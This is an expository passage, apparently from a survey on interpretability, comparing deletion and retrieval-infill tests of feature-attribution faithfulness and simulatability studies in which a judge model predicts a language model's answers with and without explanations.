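In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared two ways of handling the words that a test doesn't keep, using seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. One deletes those words, and the other, retrieval infill, replaces them with words from other texts, excluding any known to signal a label. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and compared them with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is no better than chance. Comparing sets of equal size avoids the problem that Huang and Chan found, where methods that kept more text looked better.

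A model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty text gets 0.50. If attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive" and the test deletes everything else, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50) = 79\%$ of the signal. If the test uses infill, which puts other words in place of the deleted ones, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score drops to 0.61, and the two words preserve 39%. The explanation beats 92% of random word sets by one method and 68% by the other.

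The choice between deletion and infill reversed some verdicts. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill, while the win rate for gradient scores hardly changed (83.7% and 83.4%). In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, the choice of method moved attention across the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, and infill usually did on long film reviews.

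With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations did worse than random words. Of those 18, 14 used gradients, half of all the gradient results. A few of the 14 were within two points of 50%, so they are better described as no different from random, but eight were below 45%. The gradients often ranked function words at the start of a sentence above words like "gorgeous". Gradient length had been nearly perfect on BERT with planted words, but that success evidently doesn't extend to newer models on ordinary text.

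The win rates also depended on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on e-SNLI, gradients had a win rate of 14.7% with one version of the instructions and 68.6% with another. GPT-2 was right about a third of the time on this three-way task, so it was essentially guessing, and there may have been little reasoning for any explanation to capture.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both deletion and infilling, and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty. This seems right, although agreement isn't proof, since text with words deleted is unnatural and infilled text may contain evidence for another answer. They also compared win rates with how well the selected words matched human rationales on e-SNLI. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 for three models. The samples were too small to rule out a weak relationship, but we can predict very little about an explanation's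 win rate from how well it matches human rationales.

### Predicting what the model will answer next

Another way to evaluate an explanation is to test whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour on a new input. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did this with 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. A language model answered one question, and the answer was accompanied by an explanation. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the model's answer to the other question, with and without the explanation.

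Some explanations were feature attributions turned into sentences, such as "The model mainly relies on the sentence…". The scores came from removing parts of the passage and measuring the effect, not from gradients. Other explanations were text that the model wrote itself. (The paper calls these rationales, but they aren't selected parts of the input.) The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, averaged over Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

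| Explanation | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 |
| Most important sentence | 13.8 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.6 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten fluently by another model | 2.1 |
| Most important word | −0.3 |

Whole sentences helped a lot here, but single words didn't. For Llama, the most important sentence gained 16.9 points and a random sentence only 4.5, so attribution accounted for some of the gain. Length doesn't explain the pattern, because the fluent rewrites were about as long as the model's own reasoning, roughly 31 words, and gained almost nothing.

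A serious complication is that the prompt printed in the paper gives the judge both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes or summarizes the passage therefore supplies facts the judge needs for the second question, even if it reveals nothing about the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2, so most of its value came from information about the passage that was useful whichever model was answering.

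The gain from attributed sentences also depended on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, that gain fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points for Llama, while the gain from Llama's own reasoning fell only from 24.0 to 17.9. Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the larger ones' answers, with or without explanations as extra training material. Only the reasoning written before the answer helped consistently.
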